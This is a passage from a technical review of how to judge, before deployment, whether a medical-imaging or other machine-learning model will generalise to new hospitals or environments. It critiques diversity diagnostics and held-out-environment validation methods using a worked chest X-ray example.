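Training on random sets of hospitals would still not separate the value of a hospital's images from the quality of its labels. Adding Mount Sinai to a training set, for example, would add its looser definition of pneumonia along with new patients and scanners. To separate these effects, one group of radiologists could relabel a sample from every hospital to a common standard. Researchers could then train one model on these images with each hospital's own labels and another with the common labels.

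## Diagnostics computed from the training environments

A matched-size comparison needs more hospitals than most developers can recruit, and retraining for every set of hospitals. A diversity diagnostic would take far less work, since the developer computes it from data already in hand. Some proposals need only the labelled training data, while others also need a trained model. Some well-known methods also need unlabelled inputs from the target environment, so they do not satisfy a strict reading of "before deployment".

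### Methods that need inputs from the new hospital

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which predicts a model's error from its confidence on unlabelled inputs. Using held-back images from the training hospitals, the developer picks a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate on those images. If 30 per cent of a new hospital's images fall below the same threshold, the predicted error there is 30 per cent. On re-collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new photographs showed subtypes of object that were missing from training, they were off by 7 to 18 points. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift,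 because the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different correct answers.

Neighbourhood invariance, also called local manifold smoothness, measures how often a model keeps its answer when the input is slightly altered. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each input from the target environment and recorded the share that received the model's most common answer. Across more than 3,000 models, those with a higher share were usually more accurate in the target environment. On images, the measure ranked models better than average thresholded confidence did, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.54. The correlation depended on the type of alteration, and was only 0.21 when they randomly erased patches. To predict a model's accuracy from the measure, they also needed other models'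 accuracies in the target environment, which requires labelled data from that environment.

Even with the extra data, neither method would detect a classifier that relies only on the corner mark. At every hospital, half the images carry the mark, so the classifier is just as confident at hospital C as at A and B. Average thresholded confidence would predict 15 per cent error, but the true error is 90 per cent. The classifier's neighbourhood invariance would be perfect, because alterations that leave the mark intact would never change its answer.

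### The range of correlations across environments

Zhou and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only labelled training data. Their formal separation γ is the largest difference in any spurious feature's effect between two environments, but a developer does not know which features are spurious. The estimate therefore uses all of them:

1. In each environment, calculate the correlation between each feature and the label.
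2. For each feature, subtract its lowest correlation from its highest.
3. Take the median of these ranges over all the features.

In symbols,

γ̂ = medianⱼ (maxₑ ρₑ,ⱼ − minₑ ρₑ,ⱼ),

where ρₑ,ⱼ is the correlation of feature j with the label in environment e.

Suppose the developer of the X-ray classifier has data from hospitals A, B, D and E, and three yes-or-no features: signs in the lungs, the corner mark, and blur. Half the patients at each hospital are sick, and each feature is right equally often for sick and healthy patients. A feature's correlation with the diagnosis is then twice its accuracy, minus 1, so an accuracy of 75 per cent gives a correlation of 0.5.

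| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital D | Hospital E | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mark | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blur | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The median range is 0.3, so γ̂ is 0.3.

The median keeps one noisy feature from dominating the result, but it can hide the most useful information. If the mark's correlation reversed to −0.8 at hospital E, its range would rise to 1.6, but γ̂ would still be 0.3. In a network with hundreds of features, a few could encode the mark and vary widely between hospitals without changing the median. The individual ranges are more informative than the median, and Zhou and colleagues suggest looking at them too.

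A high γ̂ does not guarantee that the environments expose every combination of features. Hospitals 1 and 2 did not expose the sum of mark and blur. Mark and blur each have a correlation of 0.71 at one hospital and 0 at the other, while the correlation for the lungs does not vary. The median range is therefore 0.71, although the sum has the same correlation at both hospitals. If a network had merged mark and blur into a single feature, that feature's range would be zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on how the data are divided into features.

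Differences in disease rates also raise the estimate. For example, a lung sign might appear in 75 per cent of sick patients and 25 per cent of healthy ones. Its correlation with the diagnosis would be 0.48 at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2 per cent and 0.12 at the NIH rate of 1.2 per cent. The range of 0.36 would count as diversity, although a difference in disease rates can create a shortcut instead of exposing one.

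### How much of the range is noise

A range can only be zero or positive, so random error pushes it up. If a feature has no relation to the diagnosis at any hospital, its measured correlation in n images from one hospital still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 images. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard deviations on average, so with 100 images from each of four hospitals, noise alone produces a range of about 0.2.

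| Images from each environment | Average range from noise, 4 environments | Average range from noise, 10 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Taking the median over many features does not help, because noise inflates all their ranges. Adding environments makes the inflation worse, since the highest and lowest of ten draws are further apart than those of four. A developer who adds six hospitals identical to the first four would see γ̂ rise.

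To check γ̂, the developer can reassign the images to hospitals at random, keeping the number of images per hospital the same, and recalculate it. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect if the hospitals did not differ. Only the amount by which the original γ̂ exceeds these values is evidence of diversity.

### Six settings on three datasets

Zhou and colleagues first tested how much diversity matters on artificial data. The task was to pick out the 4 invariant features among 20, using four environments. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features found rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Picking four features at random would find 20 per cent on average, so at γ = 0.1 the method did no better than guessing. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70 to 100 per cent. These experiments support the theory but do not test the estimate,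 because the researchers set the diversity themselves.

On a harder set of artificial problems, an exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. If a developer's method fails to find invariant features, the cause may therefore be too limited a search rather than a lack of diversity in the environments.

They then calculated γ̂ on image datasets, including the coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds, using the features in the last hidden layer of a network trained by ERM. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Waterbirds contains land and water birds, and the spurious feature is the background. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy.

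| Dataset and setting | γ̂ | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, γ = 0 | 0.12 | 54% | 61% |
| Coloured digits, γ = 0.8 | 0.45 | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA, shared bias 0.9 | 0.18 | 76% | 82% |
| CelebA, shared bias 0 | 0.38 | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds, shared bias 0.9 | 0.22 | 68% | 74% |
| Waterbirds, shared bias 0 | 0.42 | 84% | 86% |

In each dataset, the setting with the higher γ̂ had the higher worst-group accuracy. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for using the estimate in practice, but the comparison includes only three pairs of settings, one per dataset. Across datasets, the estimate predicts accuracy poorly. Among the three high-diversity settings, IRM accuracy fell as γ̂ rose.

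The coloured digits also show that γ̂ can be above zero when the training environments have no diversity. In the first row, colour was equally reliable in all of them, and γ̂ was still 0.12.

A more serious problem is that the researchers varied diversity in CelebA and Waterbirds by weakening a bias that all the environments shared, from 0.9 to 0. This makes gender or background a worse predictor in every environment, so ordinary pooled training (ERM) is less likely to rely on it. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds, compared with 8 and 12 for IRM. If the gain had come from comparing environments, IRM should have benefited more. It is also unclear why γ̂ roughly doubled, because weakening a shared bias does not by itself make the environments differ more.

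The coloured-digit experiments did vary the difference between environments, but pooled training benefits there too. If colour's error rates in two equally large environments differ by 0.8, their average must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Colour is then almost useless in the pooled data, which is the same confound as in Zheng and Teng's experiments.

More data also helped when diversity stayed the same. With γ at 0.4, increasing the training set from 500 to 2,000 coloured digits raised IRM's accuracy in the test environment from 72 to 91 per cent. A model that could not use colour, because it was trained on greyscale images, improved from 82 to 93 per cent.

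Because γ̂ depends on which network supplies the features, a low value can mean either that the environments do not vary the spurious feature or that the network has stopped representing it. As IRM trained on the coloured digits, γ̂ on its own features fell from 0.040 to 0.011, while worst-group accuracy rose from 71 to 84 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network was suppressing colour. They therefore recommend computing γ̂ on a preliminary ERM model.

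### From a reading to a decision

Zhou and colleagues turn the estimate into a flowchart, which they describe as a heuristic aid. The developer first trains a preliminary ERM model and computes γ̂ on its features. If γ̂ is small, they advise collecting more diverse environments before collecting more data from similar ones. Otherwise, the developer estimates n*, the number of examples each environment must supply, by substituting γ̂ for γ in its formula, in which n* is inversely proportional to γ². If the available data fall far short of n*, they recommend collecting more examples or reducing the number of features. Finally, the developer chooses a training method that suits the data, such as IRM if the environments are informative.

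The steps are in a sensible order but are hard to apply. The accompanying guide does not define "small", and a threshold from one dataset might not suit another with different features or sample sizes. The formula for n* includes an unknown constant and the number of invariant features, which the developer is trying to find.

Noise makes the second step worse. If the true range is 0.1 and noise raises the estimate γ̂ to 0.2, the formula understates the data needed by a factor of four. If the environments do not vary the spurious features, a noisy γ̂ of 0.2 would still give a finite n*, and the developer might collect that many images without benefit.

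### Differences in appearance and differences in correlation

A single number cannot distinguish two hospitals whose images look different from two where the same mark means different things. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate these as diversity shift and correlation shift. Let p and q be the distributions in two environments, and z a value of the features that do not determine the correct answer. S contains the values that occur in only one environment, and T those that occur in both. The two measures are

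D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both range from 0 to 1. If one environment contains only photographs and the other only sketches, D_div for style is ½(1 + 1) = 1.

For the corner mark, D_div is zero between any two of the hospitals, because images with and without it occur at all of them. Half the images carry the mark at both A and C. The chance that a patient with the mark is sick is 90 per cent at A and 10 per cent at C, and the chance of being healthy differs by the same 80 points. The sum over the two diagnoses is therefore 1.6, and it is also 1.6 for images without the mark. This gives

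D_cor = ½(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

Between A and B, D_cor is only 0.1.

Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which environment an example comes from, given both the image and its label. They estimate the distribution of the network's internal features in each environment, then use it to approximate the two integrals. To test this on coloured digits, they set the colour–label rate to 0.1 in one environment and moved it from 0.9 to 0.1 in the other. The estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to zero. Two general-purpose measures of the distance between distributions barely changed, so a comparison of overall appearance would have missed the shift.

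Ye and colleagues classified benchmarks by measuring diversity shift and correlation shift between the training and test data. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, which includes photographs and sketches, and correlation shift dominated in the coloured digits. None of the 15 specialised methods they tested consistently beat ERM on both kinds of benchmark. IRM scored 60.2 per cent on the coloured digits, about twice ERM's 29.9, but fell below ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues caution that the size of a shift does not indicate how hard generalisation will be.

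A developer without target data could compute the same quantities between pairs of training environments, but would have to interpret them differently. A large correlation shift between training and target data suggests that a shortcut may fail, while a large shift between two training environments is useful because it gives methods such as IRM differences to compare. A shift near zero between training environments would suggest that such methods have little to compare, however different the images look.

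The size of the shift between training hospitals does not predict the shift to the target. The mark's D_cor is 0.1 between training hospitals A and B, but 0.8 between A and the target, C. The definition of D_cor also assumes that every environment follows the same labelling rule. If Mount Sinai labels pneumonia more loosely than other hospitals, the relation between lungs and label also changes, and the estimate would count that change as a correlation shift.

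### Whether the inputs reveal the environment

A simpler test is whether the inputs reveal which environment they came from. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, apply it to industrial sensor data. Their training method penalises differences in error between environments. They argue that this penalty has no effect if the inputs do not reveal the environment.

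They calculate the mutual information between the environment label and each input variable, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent, and at most 1.10 nats with three equally large environments. They require at least one variable to reach 0.05 nats. The highest values in their four datasets, which cover truck faults, simulated jet engines, gas sensors and metro trains, were between 0.40 and 0.63 nats.

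All four datasets passed the test easily, so the results don't show whether it can separate useful environments from useless ones. For the truck and metro data, the researchers created the environments themselves by clustering. They clustered the metro data directly on the input variables, which almost guarantees that those variables reveal the environment.

Hospitals A and B would fail the test, even though comparing them exposes the mark. The mark and the lung signs each appear in half the images at both hospitals, so neither feature alone identifies the hospital. Together they give almost no information about it (about 0.001 nats), because they agree only slightly more often at A than at B. The hospitals differ in how the mark relates to the diagnosis, which the inputs alone do not show. The network that Ye and colleagues train also receives the label, so it can detect this difference.

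Passing the diagnostic is not reassuring either. The X-ray collections in the study by Compton and colleagues would pass because a network can easily tell which collection an image came from, but this also lets the network use the hospital as a shortcut.

Cao and colleagues add a check for such shortcuts. They measure how much information the true answers carry about the environment and subtract how much an ordinary model's predictions carry. The difference was within 0.003 nats of zero in three datasets and −0.161 in the metro data, and they conclude that none of the four has a shortcut from environment to answer. But a model that had learned the shortcut could pass this check. Zech's network got much of its score from telling hospitals apart, so its predictions would also carry a lot of information about the hospital. In the metro data, the predictions carried more information about the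 environment than the true answers did. The researchers attribute this to the clustering, but a model that relied on the environment could also produce a negative difference.

### An empty answer as a warning

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, has a built-in warning for training environments that do not differ. The method tests every possible set of the listed variables and accepts a set if the relation between those variables and the outcome looks the same in every environment. It returns only the variables that all the accepted sets share. If the environments do not differ, it accepts every set, including the one with no variables, so the accepted sets share nothing and the result is empty.

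The table shows what would happen with unlimited X-rays from three different groups of hospitals.

| Variables in the set | Two hospitals, mark right 85% of the time at both | Hospitals A and B | A, B and a hospital where lung signs are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept | reject |
| Lungs | accept | accept | accept |
| Mark | accept | reject | reject |
| Lungs and mark | accept | reject | reject |
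| Answer | empty | empty | lungs |

In the first group, the empty answer correctly indicates that nothing distinguishes the mark from the lungs. Hospitals A and B also give an empty answer, although their data do show that the mark is unreliable. Half the patients are sick at both hospitals, so a prediction that ignores every variable also looks invariant. The two hospitals therefore fail Patel's second condition, that the environments must vary the causes and not only the effects. Adding the third hospital, which has a different disease rate, makes the method return the lungs.

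An empty answer therefore shows that something is missing but doesn't identify what. The list of accepted sets is more informative, because all four sets pass in the first group but only two pass at A and B. With few patients, an empty answer may mean only that the tests were too weak to reject anything. The method may also accept no set, for instance if the hospitals define pneumonia differently. It also needs a list of meaningful variables, which a developer working from pixels does not have.

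### The geometry of a model's internal features

The remaining proposal examines the trained model instead of comparing environments. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for numbers, computed only from a model and data like its training data, that predict how the model will perform on data unlike its training data. They liken this approach to medicine's use of cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood the mechanism.

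They treat the internal features of all the images in one class as a cloud of points. They then project the clouds onto random subspaces and find N, the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier can still separate them at least half the time. Their theory gives

N = P·D/(Ψ(1 + R⁻²)),

where P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D describes how many directions each cloud varies in, counting mainly the points that matter for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the cloud's spread. The effective utility Ψ is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires.

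Chou and colleagues trained many networks with different architectures and training settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise classes that had not appeared in the original training. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed widely in accuracy on the new ones. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility tended to do worse on the new classes.

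The markers also helped choose between published networks. PyTorch, a software library, offers two trained versions of many image networks, the second more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 architectures, the markers clearly pointed to one version, and the researchers compared both versions of each on nine new datasets. The version the markers pointed to did better in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while the version with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37 per cent. Results varied by architecture, and for one large network the version the markers pointed to did better on only one of the nine datasets.

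The X-ray developer, however, needs the same classifier to make the same diagnosis on images from another hospital, not a retrained classifier that recognises new classes. The closest experiment in the study kept the original ten classes and used corrupted versions of the training photographs, with added noise or changed brightness. In that experiment, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the geometric pattern did not hold.

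Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with low dimension and utility rely on a few specialised features, which fits explanations based on shortcuts. They did not test whether these networks used particular shortcuts. They also did not vary the number or diversity of training environments, so a developer could not tell from a low value whether to collect data from more hospitals or just change the training settings. An untrained network has a very high effective dimension but generalises poorly, so the markers are useful only for comparing networks with similar accuracy on familiar data.

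### A spurious feature that never varies

None of these diagnostics can detect a spurious feature that has the same relation to the answer in every training environment, because such a feature looks invariant.

Suppose the mark had been right 85 per cent of the time at both A and B. Its correlation with the diagnosis would be 0.7 at each, so its range would be zero, like that of the lungs, and its correlation shift would also be zero. Tests of whether the inputs reveal the hospital would not single out the mark, and the geometry of a network's features does not show which features are medically relevant.

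No diagnostic computed from the training data alone can show whether the mark will stay reliable at other hospitals. Two countries could have identical training data from hospitals A and B, yet in the first the mark is right 85 per cent of the time at every other hospital, while in the second its relationship to the label reverses at hospital C. The diagnostic must give the same result in both countries, although a classifier that relies on the mark works in the first and fails at hospital C in the second. The same limitation applies to CoinRun when the coin's position is fixed during training.

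A high reading does not rule this out either. Suppose five features have ranges of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, where the two zeros belong to the lungs and the mark. The median is 0.3, the same as in the example where the mark varied. The environments are diverse in the other three features, but the mark, which will cause the failure, does not vary.

Invariant causal prediction offers some protection, because it keeps only the variables that all the accepted sets share. If the mark were right 85 per cent of the time everywhere and one training hospital had more patients with lung signs, the method would accept both "lungs" and "lungs and mark", and return only the lungs. A developer who instead chose the most accurate accepted set would include the mark. The protection also works only if someone has listed the mark as a separate variable.

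A developer can still use the individual ranges. A feature that predicts the diagnosis well and never varies is either a real sign of disease or a shortcut that the training hospitals share. The numbers are the same in both cases, but a radiologist who knows the mark comes from the portable scanner can tell which it is. The developer can then look for a hospital that uses the scanner differently, or edit the mark out of some images and see whether the predictions change.

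## Testing on held-out environments

Checking individual features works only if someone recognises the suspicious one. A developer can also look for failures without knowing their cause. The developer sets aside some of the training hospitals to stand in for new ones, trains the model on the rest, and measures its accuracy at the hospitals set aside.

The held-out data determine what the test measures. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises deciding first what will be new at deployment and then splitting the data accordingly. A developer who plans to use an X-ray model at new hospitals would therefore hold back whole hospitals, because holding back random X-rays from every hospital tests the model only on new patients at familiar hospitals.

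### Leaving out one environment at a time

With few hospitals, a developer may be reluctant to give any up for good. Leave-one-environment-out validation lets each one serve for both training and testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way to choose a model's settings, such as how fast it learns:

1. Pick a combination of settings.
2. Train a model with these settings on all the training environments but one, and measure its accuracy on the one left out.
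3. Repeat this for every other environment and average the accuracies.
4. Do the same for other combinations of settings, and choose the one with the highest average.
5. Train a final model with the chosen settings on all the training environments.

Suppose the developer has equal amounts of data from hospitals A, B and C, and trains by ERM:

| Trained on | Mark's accuracy in the pooled data | Rule learned | Tested at | Accuracy |
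|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85% | Go by the mark | C | 10% |
| A and C | 50% | Go by the lungs | B | 75% |
| B and C | 45% | Go by the lungs | A | 75% |
| A, B and C (final model) | 60% | Go by the lungs | – | 75% at all three |

The three test results average 53 per cent, but the final model is 75 per cent accurate everywhere. The average is too low because leaving out C removes the only hospital that exposes the mark. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes a similar effect when a single example is left out for testing, which shifts the average of the remaining data away from that example.

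The held-out score can also be too high. If the developer has data only from hospitals A and B, both models learn the mark and score 80 and 90 per cent at their held-out hospitals. The average is 85 per cent, but the final model fails at C.

### Comparing ways to choose settings

DomainBed compares leave-one-environment-out validation with two other rules. One chooses the settings that do best on held-back images from the training environments. The other uses images from the test environment, which a developer would not have, so it serves only as a reference. These are the accuracies for ERM:

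| Settings chosen by | All seven datasets | Coloured digits | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leaving out one environment at a time | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Leaving out environments gave a lower overall average than holding back images for all nine training methods. For ERM, most of the difference comes from the coloured digits. That dataset has only three environments, and one of them is used for testing. Leaving out another means training on a single environment, so a method such as IRM cannot compare environments. On the other six datasets, ERM loses less than one point.

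The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about using the method with two or three environments, but it is weaker evidence about using it with twenty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that the better result for held-back images does not make that rule the right one.

### Predicting accuracy at a new hospital

Choosing settings only requires a developer to rank them correctly, which is easier than predicting how accurate the final model will be at a new hospital. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested such predictions on 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. For each source in turn, they used the other four to estimate the AUC at a new source, then compared the estimate with the actual AUC at the source they had left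 out.

| Model | Average error, random splits | Average error, leaving out a source | Standard deviation, leaving out a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Random splits overestimated every model's performance. Leaving out sources gave average errors close to zero, partly because of the design of the experiment. Every source serves equally often as the left-out source and as the fifth source, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The remaining error is roughly the effect of training on four sources instead of three, which changed the AUC by between −0.004 and +0.030 on average.

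A developer with one new hospital cannot rely on errors cancelling out, so the standard deviation matters more. For the residual network, it is large enough that an estimate could easily be wrong by more than 0.1. *Model validation in machine learning* likewise warns of "very high uncertainty with few centers".

### How much a run of passes proves

A simpler design gives a clear guarantee. The developer trains one model, fixes it, and tests it at k further hospitals drawn at random from the population. If a share γ of all hospitals would fail the test, the chance that all k pass is (1 − γ)ᵏ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that would fail:

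γ = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

A related calculation assumes only that the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Hospitals drawn at random from one population meet this condition. The next hospital is then as likely as any of the k tested ones to be the worst, so it is worse than all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties.

| Held-out hospitals, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail | Chance that the next is worse than all of them |
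|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

After passing at four hospitals out of four, the model might still fail at half of all hospitals. If it fails at one of ten test hospitals rather than none, the upper bound on the share of all hospitals where it would fail rises from 26 to 39 per cent. More X-rays from each hospital would show more reliably whether the model passes there, but would not change these figures.

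The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the held-out hospitals to choose the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless models, each with an even chance of passing at any hospital. If the results are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one passes at all four hospitals.

### Why leave-one-out results count for less

Leaving out each of ten hospitals in turn produces ten test results, but these do not justify the 26 per cent bound. The results come from ten different models, and any two models share eight of their nine training hospitals. Each hospital also provides test data for one model and training data for the other nine, so one unusual hospital can affect all ten results.

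Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, measured the effect of such overlap when the left-out groups are random sets of examples. In one simulation, the usual confidence intervals missed the true error 31 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10 per cent, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. For data from several sources, Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, derive a formula for the variance of the estimated error. The formula includes the correlations between results that share a source, which a simple calculation from the spread of the results would leave out.

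Another problem is that the final model trains on all ten hospitals, so none remains to test it. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. The final model also trains on one more hospital than any model tested. An extra hospital usually helps, but Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital often lowered worst-group accuracy.

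### Guarantees for the next environment

If a model returns a range of answers instead of one, statisticians can still guarantee that the range contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) give methods for doing this for one example from a new group, such as one patient at a new hospital. The probability is an average over hospitals, so the ranges could still be wrong for every patient at a few of them.

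In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ranges they predict for a new environment contain the right answer for at least a share 1 − α of its examples. Their simpler method trains a model on some environments and holds out the others. In each held-out environment, it finds the margin of error needed to cover a share 1 − α of the examples. It then picks a margin large enough that the next environment will need a larger one with probability at most δ. With k held-out environments, even the largest margin is too small for the next environment with probability 1/(k + 1), so if δ is smaller than that, the method has to return every possible answer.

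They tried this on electrodes that measure dopamine, treating each electrode as an environment. They trained on five electrodes with about 20,000 measurements each, using half of them (two or three) to set the margin. When they set δ below about a third, the method returned the full range of 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, which is useless as a prediction. Five electrodes were too few for a δ that small, even with about 100,000 measurements in total.

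Their other method leaves out one environment at a time. Its ranges span the predictions of all the leave-one-out models, plus a margin, so the guarantee does not depend on an untested final model. With five electrodes, this method gave narrower ranges than splitting the environments into two groups. With 50 wildlife cameras, splitting gave smaller sets of possible species, because enough cameras remained for both training and testing.

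Duchi and colleagues also show that no method can give such a guarantee for each particular environment without further assumptions. A developer can therefore promise that the ranges will work at most hospitals, but not at hospital C specifically. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this work to cases where some observations from the new group are already available, but those observations are target data.

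### Average or worst case

Researchers usually average the results from held-out environments, but the average can hide large differences between them. In an example from Afendras and Markatou, three sources have average values of −μ, 0 and μ, and the model predicts the average of its training data. If the middle source is left out, the expected squared error is 1.05 however large μ is, because the averages of the other two cancel out. If either outer source is left out, the error is 1.05 + 2.25μ². With μ at 2, the three errors are 10.05, 1.05 and 10.05.

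Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, argue that the average is a poor guide to worst-case performance. For N environments, left out one at a time, they propose

worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2).

The second term allows for environments worse than any in the sample. Suppose one method has errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 per cent at four hospitals, and another has 25 per cent at each. The first has the lower average, at 20 per cent, but its score on the new measure is 50 + 40/2 = 70, compared with 25 for the second.

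The derivation of the formula assumes that the worst error in the sample is within 1/N of the full range of errors from the worst possible error. This rules out a rare hospital where the error is far higher than at the others. If we add to A and B a hospital where the mark is right 85 per cent of the time, and leave out each of the three in turn, the mark rule has errors of 10, 20 and 15 per cent. Its score is 30, but its error at C is 90 per cent. The derivation also treats the model as fixed, then assumes that adding an environment improves it.

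Testing such a measure requires many environments, so Hwang and colleagues modified five image datasets. In three, they varied the share of images whose colour disagreed with the label, from 0 to 100 per cent in one-point steps, which gave 101 environments. For PACS and VLCS, another standard benchmark, they applied 15 kinds of image corruption to the four original environments, which gave 64 environments including the originals. They trained 14 methods on a few environments and ranked the methods by each measure. The table shows how well each ranking matched the ranking by worst error over all the environments (1 is perfect agreement).

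| Dataset | Worst case plus gap | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.42 to 0.91 | −0.46 to 0.72 |
| Coloured cats and dogs | 0.25 to 0.64 | −0.55 to 0.22 |
| Small photographs with coloured lines | 0.60 to 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| Corrupted PACS, all four styles in training | 0.42 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Corrupted PACS, one style missing | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Corrupted VLCS | 0.45 to 0.91 | 0.32 to 0.86 |

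The new measure did better throughout, though often only slightly on the corrupted datasets. Its advantage was largest where most training environments shared the same link between colour and label, because an average then gives higher scores to methods that use colour. Both measures did worse when one of the PACS styles was missing from training. On the coloured digits, the new measure was least reliable with four to six training environments, about as many as most benchmarks have.

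Including the gap did not always help. The worst error alone gave a better ranking on the coloured digits, and the gap alone gave a better one on the cats and dogs. On the coloured digits, the new measure picked the best method in 25 of 36 cases, compared with 9 for the average. Always choosing the method that concentrates on the training environment with the highest error would have worked slightly better, since it was the best in 28 cases.

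The goal in these comparisons is good worst-case performance. A developer who promises good average performance over a population still has reason to use the average.

### Learning curves over environments

Held-out environments can also show whether adding more training environments is likely to help. A developer with twelve hospitals could keep four for testing and train on one, two, four and eight of the rest, with the same total number of X-rays each time. The developer could then fit a curve to the results to forecast performance with sixteen or more hospitals, much as the robotics researchers fitted a power law to rooms and objects. The last point matters most for the forecast, but there is only one way to choose all eight hospitals, compared with 70 ways to choose four of them, so the developer cannot measure how much the choice of hospitals affects that point.

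Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, use a related method to decide which differences to add. They consider factors such as lighting, table texture and camera position, usually in pairs. For each pair, they remove all the demonstrations that vary those factors, add them back in steps, and train a robot policy at each step. About four policies are enough to fit

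success rate = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ, with a > 0 and b < 0,

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the chosen factors and m is the number of other demonstrations. They then collect more data for the pair with the largest predicted gain. In five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way led to an average success rate of 66.9 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent when they divided the demonstrations equally among the factors. In one real task, putting a mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to between 0 and 60 demonstrations closely predicted the success rates at 80 and 160.

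The forecasts became less useful further out. In a simulated task of inserting a peg, which began with 480 demonstrations, the success rates were:

| Extra demonstrations | All for the best pair | In proportion to predicted gains | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.1% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| 500 | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% |

All three strategies did worse with 500 extra demonstrations than with 20, although the fitted formula can only rise as demonstrations are added. Zha and colleagues suggest that performance had levelled off and that evaluation was noisy. But they ran about 4,800 trials per policy, so chance in the trials alone would explain a drop of only about one point. Variation between training runs may explain more. Training also lasted the same time for every dataset, so it repeated each demonstration less often in the larger ones.

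These curves are plotted against the number of demonstrations, not environments. The researchers used only four table textures in training, so extra demonstrations added no new textures. They also measured success in the target environments. Another version of their method avoids running the robot there, but still compares the training images with images from the target. A developer without target data would have to use held-out training environments instead.

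A flat curve is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model has learned everything it needs or that every added hospital has the same misleading mark. If all twelve hospitals resemble A and B, accuracy stays near 85 per cent however many of them the developer uses.

### What holding out costs

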